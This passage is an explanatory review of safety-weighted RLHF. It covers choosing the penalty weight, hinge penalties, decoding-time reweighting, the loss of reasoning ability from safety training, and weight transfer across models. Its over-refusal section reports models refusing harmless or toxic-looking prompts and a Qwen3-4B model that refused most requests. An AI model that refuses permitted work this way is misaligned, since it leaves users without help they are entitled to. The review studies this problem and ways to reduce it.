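The variance identity suggests why the weight λ climbs so steeply. As λ rises, probability concentrates on low-cost responses, so the variance in cost shrinks and each further increase in λ lowers the average cost by less. The average cost falls by 0.23 per unit of weight between weights of 0.605 and 1.662, but by only 0.009 per unit between 1.662 and 17.373.

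Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the estimated weight, but it is too loose to be useful at this scale, so the evidence that the method works is experimental. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, weights go up to 2, and β = 1, then with 20 responses per prompt, one term in the bound on the error in the average cost is about 18,000, although the cost can't exceed 1.

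How much the weight seems to matter also depends on which model scores the responses. By the scores of separately trained reward and cost models, a weight of 0 gave very harmful responses, and raising the weight from 0.6 to 2 reduced helpfulness with little gain in safety. By GPT-4o-mini's scores, all three weights performed about equally well. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained models, so Chittepu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini mostly scored overall quality.

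Another way to avoid retraining is to reweight the output probabilities of existing models. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) does this to vary β. If p is a model trained at strength β, then p₀ × (p/p₀)ᵏ, rescaled to sum to 1, is the optimum for strength β/k.

By the same algebra, if p and q are the optimal models for λ = 0 and λ = 1, the optimum for any weight λ is proportional to p^(1 − λ) × q^λ. In version A, combining the rows for λ = 0 and λ = 1 this way reproduces the row for λ = 1.5. For language models, the result is exact only for whole responses. Applying it token by token is an approximation, because the correct probability of the next token depends on everything that could follow.

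### Fixed penalties and stricter constraints

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed weight but use a hinge penalty on the average cost. They prove that a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps this cost no more than ε above the limit, where R_max is the largest possible reward. (The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as −R_max, the weight has to be twice as large.)

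In practice, they chose the weight by experiment. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10 during training, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, were still unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, every response was safe but many became much less helpful. In theory, raising a hinge weight beyond its critical value doesn't change the optimum. An average limit also doesn't require every response to be safe, so training at 30 probably overshot. The two settings differed in both the size of the weight and whether it varied, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

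Their other experiments suggest that the cost model matters at least as much as the form of the penalty. Human evaluators judged these shares of responses safe:

| Cost model | Adaptive linear penalty | Fixed hinge penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| from Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| from Pandit and colleagues | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled examples and found that it marked 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 85% to 96% for their cost models. Neither paper explains the difference.

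One of two smaller sweeps with linear weights is in *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 at a weight of 0.1. Training often became unstable at 0.2 and 1, so the usable range of weights may have been narrow for reasons unrelated to the optimal policy.

*SafeCRS* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to recommend films without suggesting any that are unsuitable for the user. Raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 2 steadily reduced violations and changed the share of relevant films found by less than 0.3%. The method first rescales each reward to a common spread, which may explain why the weight had so little effect. But the paper also lists weights of 30 for relevance and 0.1 for safety, so it isn't clear what ratio the sweep covered.

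Other successors to Safe RLHF change what the constraint covers, because a limit on average cost allows some very harmful responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide one. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives each training example its own constraint and multiplier. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits how much safety the model may lose at each step of fine-tuning, and corrects any update that would exceed the limit. When the researchers fine-tuned three models on three tasks with harmful examples in the data, their method had the lowest or nearly the lowest harm in almost every case, with a modest loss of accuracy.

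### Over-refusal

On a harmless prompt, where neither helping nor refusing has a penalty, λ drops out of the softmax formula, so even a very large weight should leave the model as helpful as before. In practice, however, safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

One cause of unnecessary refusals is a cost model that mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones. Another is that the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similarly the network represents them. In its experiments, safety training enabled Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B to resist over 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic.

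*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B with a reward for safety alone, which is like using a very large λ. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. Training with a second reward, which also penalised excessive refusal, raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97 without refusing so many requests.

A penalty for over-refusal adds another weight to choose. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that take both images and text. At first, it gave safety and over-refusal about equal weight, and the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. Making the safety weight much larger than the over-refusal weight solved this.

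A weight can also affect how a model refuses. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-4B on a request for sexually explicit writing. The version with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 simply refused, while the version with a weight of 0.5 refused but offered to write a milder romantic scene. This is only one example, but it shows a difference that would not appear in a count of refusals.

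Some methods apply the safety weight while the model is writing. SafeDecoding shifts each token's probability by an amount α towards the probability given by a safety-trained version of the model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) varies α and finds that no fixed value gives both high safety and high usefulness. At high values, usefulness falls almost in a straight line as α rises. At low values, reducing α further barely improves usefulness but makes the model increasingly unsafe. The paper's method therefore varies α with the request.

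OpenAI instead changed what its safety training penalises. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness. A model can then earn reward for partially answering a sensitive request within the rules, whereas a reward for correct refusals doesn't encourage such answers.

### Lost reasoning ability

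Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. The term comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, who fine-tuned three reasoning models on 1,000 examples of refusals. One dataset contained short, fixed refusals, and the other contained refusals with long reasoning. Each cell gives the accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and then the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer:

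| Model | Before | Short refusals | Reasoned refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6%, 60.4% | 35.4%, 0.8% | 51.5%, 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6%, 50.7% | 40.4%, 6.3% | 54.6%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5%, 29.5% | 34.9%, 1.2% | 41.4%, 30.5% |

Short refusals made all three models much safer and much worse at science. Reasoned refusals usually had smaller effects on both, but LIMO-32B lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer. DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the reasoned refusals.

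The closest thing to a sweep is in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which varies the amount of safety training data rather than a penalty weight. More data moved the model further from its original way of reasoning and lowered its accuracy. Rewriting a fixed set of 600 examples to suit the model reduced the loss of accuracy.

Giving safety a high weight doesn't always cause large losses in capability. Qwen3-4B showed no noticeable drop on mathematics, coding and science tests even when safety was the only reward. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) compares methods that act while the model is reasoning. Inserting safety reminders into the model's reasoning lowered its score on a mathematics test by 2.2 points, while a method that alters the model's internal states lowered it by 36.8 points.

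### Whether a weight carries over to another model

None of these studies tests whether a range of weights that works well on one model or dataset also works well on another. The softmax formula suggests that it might not. Suppose the reference policy in version A is ten times as likely to go through the vase as around it. With β = 1, the two outcomes become equally likely at λ = 1 + (log 10)/4 ≈ 1.58 instead of 1, although no reward or penalty has changed.

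The reward and cost models also use different scales. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) notes that when a system adds up scores from separately trained models, the model whose scores vary most can dominate the total regardless of its weight. Rescaling the scores, as *SafeCRS* does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove the dependence on the reference model.

Chittepu and colleagues accordingly calculated a weight of 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-3B. They also used 2.0 as an example of too large a weight for Llama. The cost limits also differed (−4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen), because the original Llama model was already much less harmful according to the cost model. Pandit and colleagues likewise say that the right weight depends on the task.

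Model size can also affect over-refusal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with safety tasks at a fixed 5% of the data. In early versions, over-refusal fell by 48.7% when the model that learned from these tasks grew from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with no change to the data or training recipe.

Recalculating the weight for each model takes little computation by comparison. Chittepu and colleagues repeated their calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts in about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the results as a precaution. This allows for having too few prompts, but not for users who ask different kinds of questions, because every resample comes from the same set of prompts.
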